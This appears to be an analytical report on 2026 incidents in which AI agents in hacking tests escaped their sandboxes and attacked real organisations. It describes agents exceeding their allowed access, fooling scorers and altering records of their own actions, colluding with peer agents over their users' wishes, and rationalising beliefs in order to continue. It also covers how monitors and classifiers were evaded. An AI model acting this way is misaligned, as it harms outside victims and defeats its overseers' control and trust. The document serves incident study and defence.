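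The 2026 experiments on Mythos 5 also showed that a model's written reasoning can contain a false belief that suits its task. This can mislead a reader even if the model is hiding nothing, as it misled Anthropic's monitor.

An agent's admission that it is breaking the rules is better evidence than an excuse. An agent at OpenAI had nothing to gain by writing that Hugging Face was outside its authorisation, and it carried on anyway. Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated is weaker evidence, because that conclusion allowed it to continue.

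The best check is to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, they published their studies of AISI's incident together on 23 October. Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test and AISI had an interest in blaming the model, so a finding they agree on deserves more trust than a claim from only one of them.

### Outside scrutiny since July

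METR had examined developers' claims about their models before these incidents. It published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

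METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to find out which parts mattered. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

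At OpenAI, the investigators had access to the transcripts and interviews but not to the main model or the training data, so they could describe the behaviour in detail but not find its root cause. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the subject to the US Senate on 30 September.

In October, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the claim was probably true as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the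 public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

This review was much less extensive than the work at OpenAI, since the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's feedback.

Anthropic has since offered METR much better access. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as its own risk team does. It also gave them company computers and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, but it can require narrow redactions.

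METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. The reviewers had greater access and used extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material.

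OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors could solve one problem from the summer, since they would already be inside when an incident began and would not have to negotiate access to the records afterwards, but they would still be there by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that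 such ties could disqualify a financial auditor.

The lack of authority is the most serious of these objections. METR showed in its October review that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. By August, it had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for investigating incidents, which may help with staffing. But although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, a bank cannot remove its supervisors as Anthropic can remove evaluators.

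### Duties to report

A law could require companies to report incidents instead of leaving the decision to them. Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026) and to report incidents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026).

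A bill floated by US House lawmakers would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which it defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The breach of Hugging Face seems to fit that definition.

The effect of such a law would depend largely on how it treats structured testing. Exempting all tests would leave out nearly all the cases in which agents attacked real organisations, because those attacks happened during tests. Without any exemption, developers might have to report agents for doing something dangerous inside a sealed exercise, even though that is often the purpose of the exercise. It would be better to require reports only when an agent affected someone outside the test.

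California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law makes a narrower exception here, for deception that happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The other types involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which none of the disclosed cases caused. A company could therefore argue that the law did not require it to report a containment failure as serious as OpenAI's.

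A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes, but did not explain how to do the analysis or what records to use. The choice of records matters because METR's understanding of the Hugging Face attack changed substantially each time it received more transcripts.

Reporting deadlines also help only if companies notice their incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of attacks by their agents before they knew the attacks had happened.

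## What the cases have in common and which measures would have helped

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran these tests without a monitor that could recognise an attack on an outsider and stop it in progress. Otherwise the cases differ a good deal, and a measure that would have prevented one might have done little in another.

### The cases side by side

Times in the last column run from the agents' first known action outside their intended environment, unless the table gives another starting point.

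| Case | Safeguards | Instructions in the prompt | Enforced limit | Way out | New flaw needed to get out? | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | Classifiers off | Use the assigned flaw | No direct internet access | Flaw in the package server | Yes | Hugging Face, within 58 hours of the first theft; OpenAI, 11 days after agents got online |
| Anthropic: four incidents | Classifiers off | "No internet access" (false); no scope | None on the route the agents took | Open connection | No | Anthropic, from transcripts, after six days to about seven months |
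| AISI: attacks on developers | Classifiers off | Some systems out of scope; nothing on internet use | Separation from AISI's other systems | Internet access granted on purpose | No | A student who saw the harmful code; AISI, after three days |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google: Irregular's tests | Not reported for all three | "No internet access" (false) in OpenAI's case | None on the route the agents took | Open connection | No | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning; about two months in Google's case |
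| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | No reduction reported | Not reported | Some network limits | Open route to GitHub | No | Frontier Security; time not reported |
| Alibaba: ROME | No reduction reported | Not reported | Firewall around the training servers | Outgoing connection | None described | Alibaba Cloud's firewall; time not reported |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | Escape and send a message | Access to a few services only | Multi-step exploit | Not reported | The researcher, from the message |

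In the three best-documented cases (the first three rows), the classifiers were off, and none of the published prompts prohibited attacks on outside systems. The agents also had a lot of time, in some runs more than a day.

The intended route to the flag was often closed. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had ever solved, two of Anthropic's lost contact with their targets, and an error in AISI's prompt ruled out the proper way in. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even on tasks they could have solved properly.

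Other features appear in only one or two cases. The Hugging Face breach is the only case in which agents clearly needed to exploit a new flaw to get out. Only Irregular's tests included the false statement about internet access. Agents in separate runs worked together at OpenAI and AISI, but Anthropic found no sign of this in its incidents.

The table contains only failures, so a condition that appears in every row may not be a cause. Testers switch off the classifiers in most hacking tests, and nearly all of those tests end without an incident. Most of AISI's runs also stayed within bounds, even though they had the same open access as the ten that did not. Experiments that change one condition at a time are better evidence of causes than a list of what the failures share.

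### Why the incident rates are not comparable

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. In its first search, Anthropic found attacks in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is more than 1,900 times as high, but comparing the two reveals almost nothing about the models because the organisations counted different things in different tests.

AISI gave all its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted runs in which a model "could have obtained internet access". In many of those runs, the agent may never have found the connection or had reason to look for it, for example because it captured its flag early. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar has complained that Anthropic did not fully answer which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, nobody outside the company can work out how many of those agents were in a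 position to attack anyone.

The tasks differed too. AISI's figure comes from one long and difficult evaluation, in which some prompts wrongly made the challenge look impossible. Anthropic's figure covers a large collection of tests. In four of its six runs, the agent attacked the same company in the same exercise.

The organisations also counted different things. Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, so its ten runs include the GPT-5.6 Sol run, in which the model did not break into an outside organisation.

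AISI could search more thoroughly because it had only 122 runs, which it checked with automated scanning and expert reading. Anthropic relied on an AI agent, which overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Adding that run and reporting 7 in 141,006 would be wrong, because the overlooked transcripts may not have been among the 141,006. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the later search would be worse. The result, about one in 69 million, is nearly 3,000 times lower than the original 6 in 141,006. That drop would reflect the fact that most of the added transcripts had little to do with hacking, not any improvement in the models' behavior.

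Even within AISI's test, the rate varied widely by model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. At Mythos 5's rate, 122 runs would have produced about 26 such cases instead of ten. The sample is also small. If the runs had been independent, ten cases in 122 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

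A third estimate, based on METR's figures for OpenAI's breach, is that at most about 3.5% of the agents in the test joined the attack on Hugging Face. This figure cannot be applied to other tests either, because the agents recruited one another. If the first few had not found a place to post messages, the share might have been close to zero.

A fair comparison would give different models the same task, access and number of attempts. AISI's later simulated exercises did roughly that, and the models' rates still ranged from 0% to 60%.

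### Misconfiguration or growing capability?

Security experts who spoke to Axios in August for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) mostly blamed the people who built the test environments. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, attributes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argues that when safety testing depends entirely on the environment containing the model, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), security researchers said that companies that remove a model's guardrails could do more to secure its sandbox. The Next Web describes Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not as four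 independent model failures.

Others think the agents' growing ability was decisive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, says few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach of Hugging Face implied. According to the column, this was the first publicly known case in which an autonomous system of agents designed and carried out an attack of this kind. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own incident and warns other organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

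We can test the two claims by changing one thing at a time in the table. Suppose every tester had used the same models but had closed the connections it meant to close. The incidents in Irregular's environments would almost certainly not have happened. AISI's would still have happened, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. OpenAI's breach would also have happened, because OpenAI had already blocked direct internet access and its agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

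If the models had been weaker but the settings the same, the breach of Hugging Face would probably not have happened, since it required several new flaws and days of sustained work. Some of the attacks in Irregular's tests might still have happened. Anthropic's agents used only basic techniques, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into a real system in January.

Neither explanation fully accounts for AISI's case. Open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, which suggests that something about the models had changed. Greater capability alone does not explain the change, and how a developer trains a model evidently matters too. In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 more capable.

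Misconfiguration is therefore a good explanation of how agents reached real systems in Irregular's tests, but not of the breach of Hugging Face. Ordinary mistakes still made the agents' work easier at OpenAI, where the agents shared one credential and staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

Mistakes of this kind are common and usually harmless. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations in August, it found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. A more capable and persistent agent is more likely to find such a mistake and do damage with it. Robert Costello of Merlin Group told Axios he would expect leading AI companies to set the standard for designing systems that assume human error. Designing systems this way is sensible whichever explanation is right, because no developer can rule out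 mistakes.

### Tests of possible remedies

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from the developers, who tested their safeguards after they knew what had gone wrong.

OpenAI reports that the rate of attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the harness and instructions of its products. But it calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can drop" this far, so the figure may be the best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs, and it doesn't name the model it tested. It describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its programming agent, in another, so it may have tested both.

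OpenAI also does not report whether the agents solved fewer tasks with the product instructions. If the new instructions made agents reluctant to hack at all, the test would be safer but would measure much less.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, it had such monitors on many of its main training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not on these tests.

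The claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A test on the same incident therefore shows that the monitors can recognise a familiar attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would recognise a new one. OpenAI has not published the monitors' false-alarm rate.

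An alert a day before the breach might also have come too late for some outsiders. Agents obtained Hugging Face's first secrets early on 11 July. A little over a day before that, the agents had already been on the internet for two days and had taken over the customer's container at Modal.

OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent can carry them out. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. This result is also preliminary, and the system would have missed some dangerous actions.

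**Anthropic's classifiers and monitors.** Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several of its existing safeguards:

| Agent | Turns flagged by cyber classifiers, from actions alone | Actions blocked by auto mode | Actions flagged by the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More than 40% | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | More than 40% | 55% | About 50% |
| Internal research model | More than 40% | 7% | Incident flagged; share not reported |

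The classifiers would not help in a hacking test, although they look by far the best because one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They block all hacking, so they cannot distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on a third party. When the prompt was included, they stopped every run near the start because it described a hacking exercise.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool, is closer to what a tester needs because it checks whether an action fits the user's wishes. It did poorly with the research model, whose attack looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise. When it blocked Mythos 5, the agent often tried a slightly different way of doing the same thing. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, which works only if somebody is there to answer.

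The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, so it could not have prevented the first attack. It flagged the research model's incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the agent had not noticed and written about the harm it was causing. This makes the monitor less useful against agents that pay little attention to the damage they do.

The evidence is better for two simpler measures, explicit bans and permission to give up without penalty, because Anthropic and AISI could change one instruction and run the agent again. Bans stopped nearly all the attacks in their reruns, and permission to give up worked every time with Anthropic's research model. Most of these reruns began partway through a task, so the effect over a full run could be larger or smaller.

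It is less certain that a ban alone would have worked at OpenAI, because many of its agents attacked Hugging Face even after writing that it was outside their task. Letting agents report a task as impossible might have helped more, since so many were stuck on tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI has not published a test of that measure by itself.

### What the organisations changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all announced changes that go beyond closing the particular routes their agents used.

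The first priority was isolation. OpenAI now runs risky code in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which imitate a complete computer and separate the code from the underlying hardware. Network controls apply both at each sandbox and in the wider cluster, so an agent that gets past one layer still faces the other. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but tasks that need web content can use a store of saved pages. OpenAI is also designing the system so that a compromised program cannot change its own network limits.

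Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and has its unreleased models try to break out of them, so it can fix the weaknesses they find. It had already begun a large security effort in April, reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in that effort, "and third-party evaluations above all".

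AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges. Its staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute has not ruled out internet access because it still wants realistic tests.

Anthropic has also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before each evaluation, the organisations should check that the sandbox is closed. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. The prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and a monitor that is given this scope should watch the run and end it if the agent goes outside it. Several of these rules would probably have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments on their own,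 including the check that the sandbox is closed.

Anthropic built a monitoring classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, because an ordinary monitor could teach the model to avoid detection. Anthropic later tested its new blocking monitors on its own incidents and found that they caught the behaviour reliably, though it had built them with those incidents in mind. AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions during a run. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations.

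OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, on-call staff let the test continue even though the alert was genuine. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. If the 30-minute rule had applied from the moment of the alert, they would have had to pause the tests about two hours before agents read the 956 stored secrets. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI might not have put unusual account activity in that category.

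Such rules also depend on accurate alerts. In a blog post on the sandboxing failures, Martin Alderson warns that "detection is not containment" and argues that both companies were struggling with false positives. At Anthropic, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Staff who have to stop expensive work for every false alarm may start dismissing alerts about agents too. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem by ending the task automatically, and OpenAI is working on a way to do the same for evaluations if nobody responds.

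The organisations are also trying to reduce the pressure on agents to cheat. AISI now checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Is a sandbox enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mainly assesses other people's arguments on this question. He harshly criticizes OpenAI's response to the early warnings, saying the company rebuilt its package server in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. He also points out that agents were still getting around their restrictions in September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot.

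That episode can support either side. A month after OpenAI announced its new controls, an agent again found a route that the company had not closed. But OpenAI caught this agent and stopped the training, which it had failed to do in May and June.

The best argument for relying on sandboxes is that a barrier works regardless of the agent's beliefs or goals. OpenAI's sandbox was not a fair test of this because it gave agents access to a complicated service with its own internet connection. Anthropic now recommends sandboxes that connect only to the model, which contain far less software for an agent to attack. Anthropic scanned recent evaluations that had used its own sandbox tools and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. This result is encouraging, but the scan relied on automated monitors, which may have missed something.

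One reason not to rely on sandboxes is that they are also software and have flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who set OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber against an ordinary virtual machine. The tester had expected the model to escape, but was struck by how often it did and by the way it did so. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Even a display gave the agent more to attack. This is a strong warning to anyone using a standard product with its usual settings, but it does not show that a stripped-down sandbox behind independent network controls would also fail.

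CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, also objects that even a perfect sandbox determines only which resources an agent can reach, not what the agent may do with them. In CoSAI's example, an agent had permission to use a gym's booking service, but nothing limited it to its own user's reservation. CoSAI therefore wants separate controls that tie each action to a particular person, resource and purpose. In AISI's incident, too, the agents did harm through access that AISI had given them, without ever breaking out of their virtual machines.

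In a hacking test, a well-built sandbox could provide most of the containment, since the tester can put the target and all the necessary tools inside it. An agent that sends email or writes code for customers has to reach real people and systems to be useful. A sandbox can limit the damage such an agent does, but containment depends much more on permissions, monitoring and training than it does in a test. Even for its tests, Anthropic accepts that Claude should behave appropriately when other defences fail.

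### Newer models that are hard to contain

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Her sources said that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

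Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors may work less well on its next models than they did in its tests on the Hugging Face transcripts, in which the agents discussed their plans freely.

The report is hard to assess because its sources are anonymous and it gives no new incidents, test results or failure rates. "Difficult to contain" could mean that models break out of well-built sandboxes or that they ignore instructions inside them, and each problem would need a different remedy. But given the number of sources, the claim is unlikely to be the view of only a few disaffected employees.

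In the replies Mills quotes, the companies did not deny the report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The cases in the table are a reason to doubt that this would be enough, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, and it reached the outside world from a test.

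## What the incidents show about intent

Whether a company can safely keep a powerful model for internal use depends partly on what the model's agents are trying to do. People who ask whether the AI meant to attack anyone may have any of five questions in mind:

- Did the agent know that the act was outside its task?
- Did it believe that the targets were real?
- Did it conceal anything, and from whom?
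- Did it want anything beyond the task?
- Would it act the same way elsewhere?

### Two senses of intent

In a thin sense, an agent intends an act if it knowingly chooses the act as a means to an end. A burglar who forces a window to reach a safe intends to force it, even if he would rather have found it open. In a thicker sense, intent also involves malice or a lasting aim of the agent's own. Someone who breaks the same window every week out of hatred for the owner has intent in both senses.

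The thin sense of intent does not require consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute beliefs and goals to any system if doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. The thin sense does require knowledge, which can be partial. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a man can intentionally saw a plank without intentionally sawing Smith's plank, if he does not know the plank is Smith's. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5 certainly meant to publish a harmful package but may not have meant to publish it on the real internet.

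*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention for AI systems. Roughly, an agent acted to bring about an outcome if it could have done just as well by acting differently had that outcome been guaranteed regardless. Most of the agents at Hugging Face would have had little reason to attack if they had been sure of passing, so by this test they attacked in order to pass.

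An agent's knowledge of the task's limits and its beliefs about the targets are evidence about thin intent, while its further aims and consistency are evidence about thick intent. Concealment can be evidence about either. An agent may fool a scorer just to pass, but one that hid its activities from its developer for weeks would probably have an aim it expected the developer to oppose.

| Question | Sense | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's test |
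|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the act was outside the task? | Thin | Often, in writing | Mostly assumed they had permission | Had no explicit ban; recognised the limit in some later experiments |
| Believed the targets were real? | Thin | Yes | Opus 4.7 did; the others mostly said they did not | Uncertain |
| Concealed anything? | Either | From the scorer and security checks, rarely from people | No sign of it | From open-source developers and GitHub |
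| Wanted anything beyond the task? | Thick | Many wanted to help other agents | No sign of it | Some helped other agents |
| Would act the same way elsewhere? | Thick | Nobody has tested the main model | Sometimes, in simulations | Often for Mythos 5, in simulations |

### Knowledge of the task's limits

OpenAI's agents provide the clearest evidence of thin intent, since many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. Some agents in METR's transcripts seem to have looked to the message board for permission instead of to the user. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that nobody had posted a HOLD. It reasoned that the board did not forbid using the credentials outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it was free to try them. Checking for a HOLD shows that the agent had not lost all sense of limits, but it followed its peers' rules instead of its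 user's.

The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had less guidance on what they could attack, because their prompts did not define the scope. Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 to identify its target. On average, the model assigned a 47% probability to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated real company. It continued despite the risk of attacking an unrelated company, and usually wrote that it had permission.

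The early version of Opus 4.6 showed more confidence. It treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and suggested that they might belong to someone else in only 1%. When Anthropic asked, its answer was always that it had permission.

Both models intended to break into the systems in front of them, but there is little evidence that they intended to do so without permission. Anthropic's word "reckless" fits Opus 4.7 well because the model recognised a substantial risk to a stranger and did almost nothing to check.

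The prompt in AISI's test did not forbid attacks on outsiders. In later experiments, Mythos 5 still often said that attacking the maintainer would be out of scope, then continued the attack. Those experiments are better evidence of thin intent than the original run, in which it called the maintainer a "persona".

### Belief that the targets were real

OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company. Some hoped that it hosted part of their test, which might have made the attack more useful, but the company would still have been real.

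The Claude models' intent is harder to judge. Anthropic writes that its investigation raised the question of what it means for a model to hold a belief, and that its researchers sometimes disagreed about the answer. One practical approach is to change what an agent believes and see whether its actions change too.

Anthropic's internal research model largely passes this test. It backed off in every rerun when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, but never when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated or replaced the real company's name with a fictional one. Its belief that the situation was simulated was poorly founded, but evidently guided its behaviour.

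The model also said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones.

Mythos 5's stated beliefs had less influence on its actions. In one exchange, Anthropic asked for the probability that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding at that risk, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where Anthropic pressed the model this way after it had admitted some chance of real harm, it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only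 7% of them. The model had received no new evidence between answers, so it seems to have adjusted the probability to fit its plan.

However, Mythos 5 did not entirely ignore whether the host was real, since it abandoned its original route once Anthropic told it outright that the host was live. Anthropic also found five places in the transcript where the model wrote that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. All five concerned practical matters, and none came when it was considering a harmful act, so they are weaker signs of indifference than they appear.

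In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking task where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated at least part of the situation as fictional. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described those it dealt with as bots or actors. Mythos 5 was right to think the situations were fake, so these runs do not show a mistake, but they resemble how it treated the open-source maintainer in AISI's test.

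AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, describes the activity as directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". This wording makes clear that the targets were real, but not what the agent believed about them.

### Concealment from scorers, victims and developers

At OpenAI, the agents mainly aimed to fool the scorer. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in altering the record of their own actions, and about 50% were by looser criteria. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. METR describes these efforts as short-sighted, because the agents usually tried to get around whatever blocked their next step.

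The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and METR's clearest examples are fairly weak. One agent chose a particular stolen credential because the account looked more established, which might help its request for access to a dataset. Another considered withholding a technique from the message board, partly because wider use might get the flaw fixed. As far as METR could tell, the agents also did not disguise their reasoning, which they would have had good reason to do if they were conspiring against OpenAI's staff.

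Anthropic found no attempt by its agents to hide their actions. Mythos 5 was more open in its private notes, which may mean it was less candid with people, though Anthropic considers the effect small.

AISI's case involves much more deception of people, but Mythos 5 directed it at the developers who stood in the way of its goal. AISI describes no attempt to mislead the institute itself.

None of these cases is therefore good evidence of a sustained effort to hide from the developer or tester. But developers rely on scores to learn what their models can do, so an agent that fooled the scorer would also have misled the developer, even if it never thought about any person. Recent reports that unreleased models write cover stories for their monitors are more worrying, because they describe deception of the people in charge.

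### Helping other agents at a cost

Some agents at OpenAI put their own tasks at risk to help others. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the simplest view of motive, that each agent wanted only a high score.

One agent had promised to shut down its own target program so the group could see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. It later asked for two more hours, and another agent urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead with the shutdown, although METR did not confirm this.

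In a similar experiment, another agent was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for a death that cannot be undone. Several agents seem to have disabled themselves while testing ways to falsify records. During one such experiment, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not have time to confirm that the experiment caused this.

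Many of the agents that volunteered already expected to fail. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, METR's Cotra says that having little budget left also made it more rational for agents to take on these experiments. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions a debate over whether volunteering was a sacrifice.

These points show that some agents gave up little by helping, but they do not explain why an agent that cared only about its own score would help at all. Some agents set up programs to post information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers. Their runs would be over by then, so they could not use the results. One agent wrote that it would not see the evidence itself but that helping its peers was altruistic.

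METR also found only a few cases in which one agent explicitly offered help in return for help. It did not notice agents trying to free-ride by leaving useful work to others, which would have made sense for an agent that cared only about its own score.

The strict view that only the score mattered is therefore wrong for at least some agents. Still, their behavior can be explained without loyalty. If OpenAI rewarded agents for a team's success when it trained them to work together, they may have learned to help whoever seemed to be on their team. Some may have just followed orders, like the agent that wrote, "We should obey collective." Copies of one model with nearly identical tasks may also not have clearly distinguished their own success from that of the others.

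All these explanations involve a motive beyond the agent's own score, but none involves a lasting aim. The agents helped one another to pass a test. METR found some interest among the agents in building up "generic capabilities" for the community of peers, which is closer to a wider ambition. But helping peers or strengthening the group was the least common motive in METR's analysis of why agents joined the attack.

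An aim can also outlast the agents that pursue it. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents running a different model found the old messages on 19 July and finally got the test to load the easier programs that earlier agents had prepared. Most of those earlier agents had stopped running a week before. The later agents did not need a lasting goal of their own to continue the project, because the earlier ones had left notes for completing it.

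In the other two sets of cases, Anthropic and AISI both concluded that the agents were trying to complete the assigned task.

### Behaviour in other settings

A model with a lasting aim or character should show it outside one unusual test. There is little evidence on whether OpenAI's main research model does, because METR could neither run the model nor look for a wider pattern.

Much more is known about Claude. Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials without being asked. Anthropic also looked for biased reasoning in training, where a model recognises a constraint and then justifies getting around it. It found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models. For Mythos 5, the most common form was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation.

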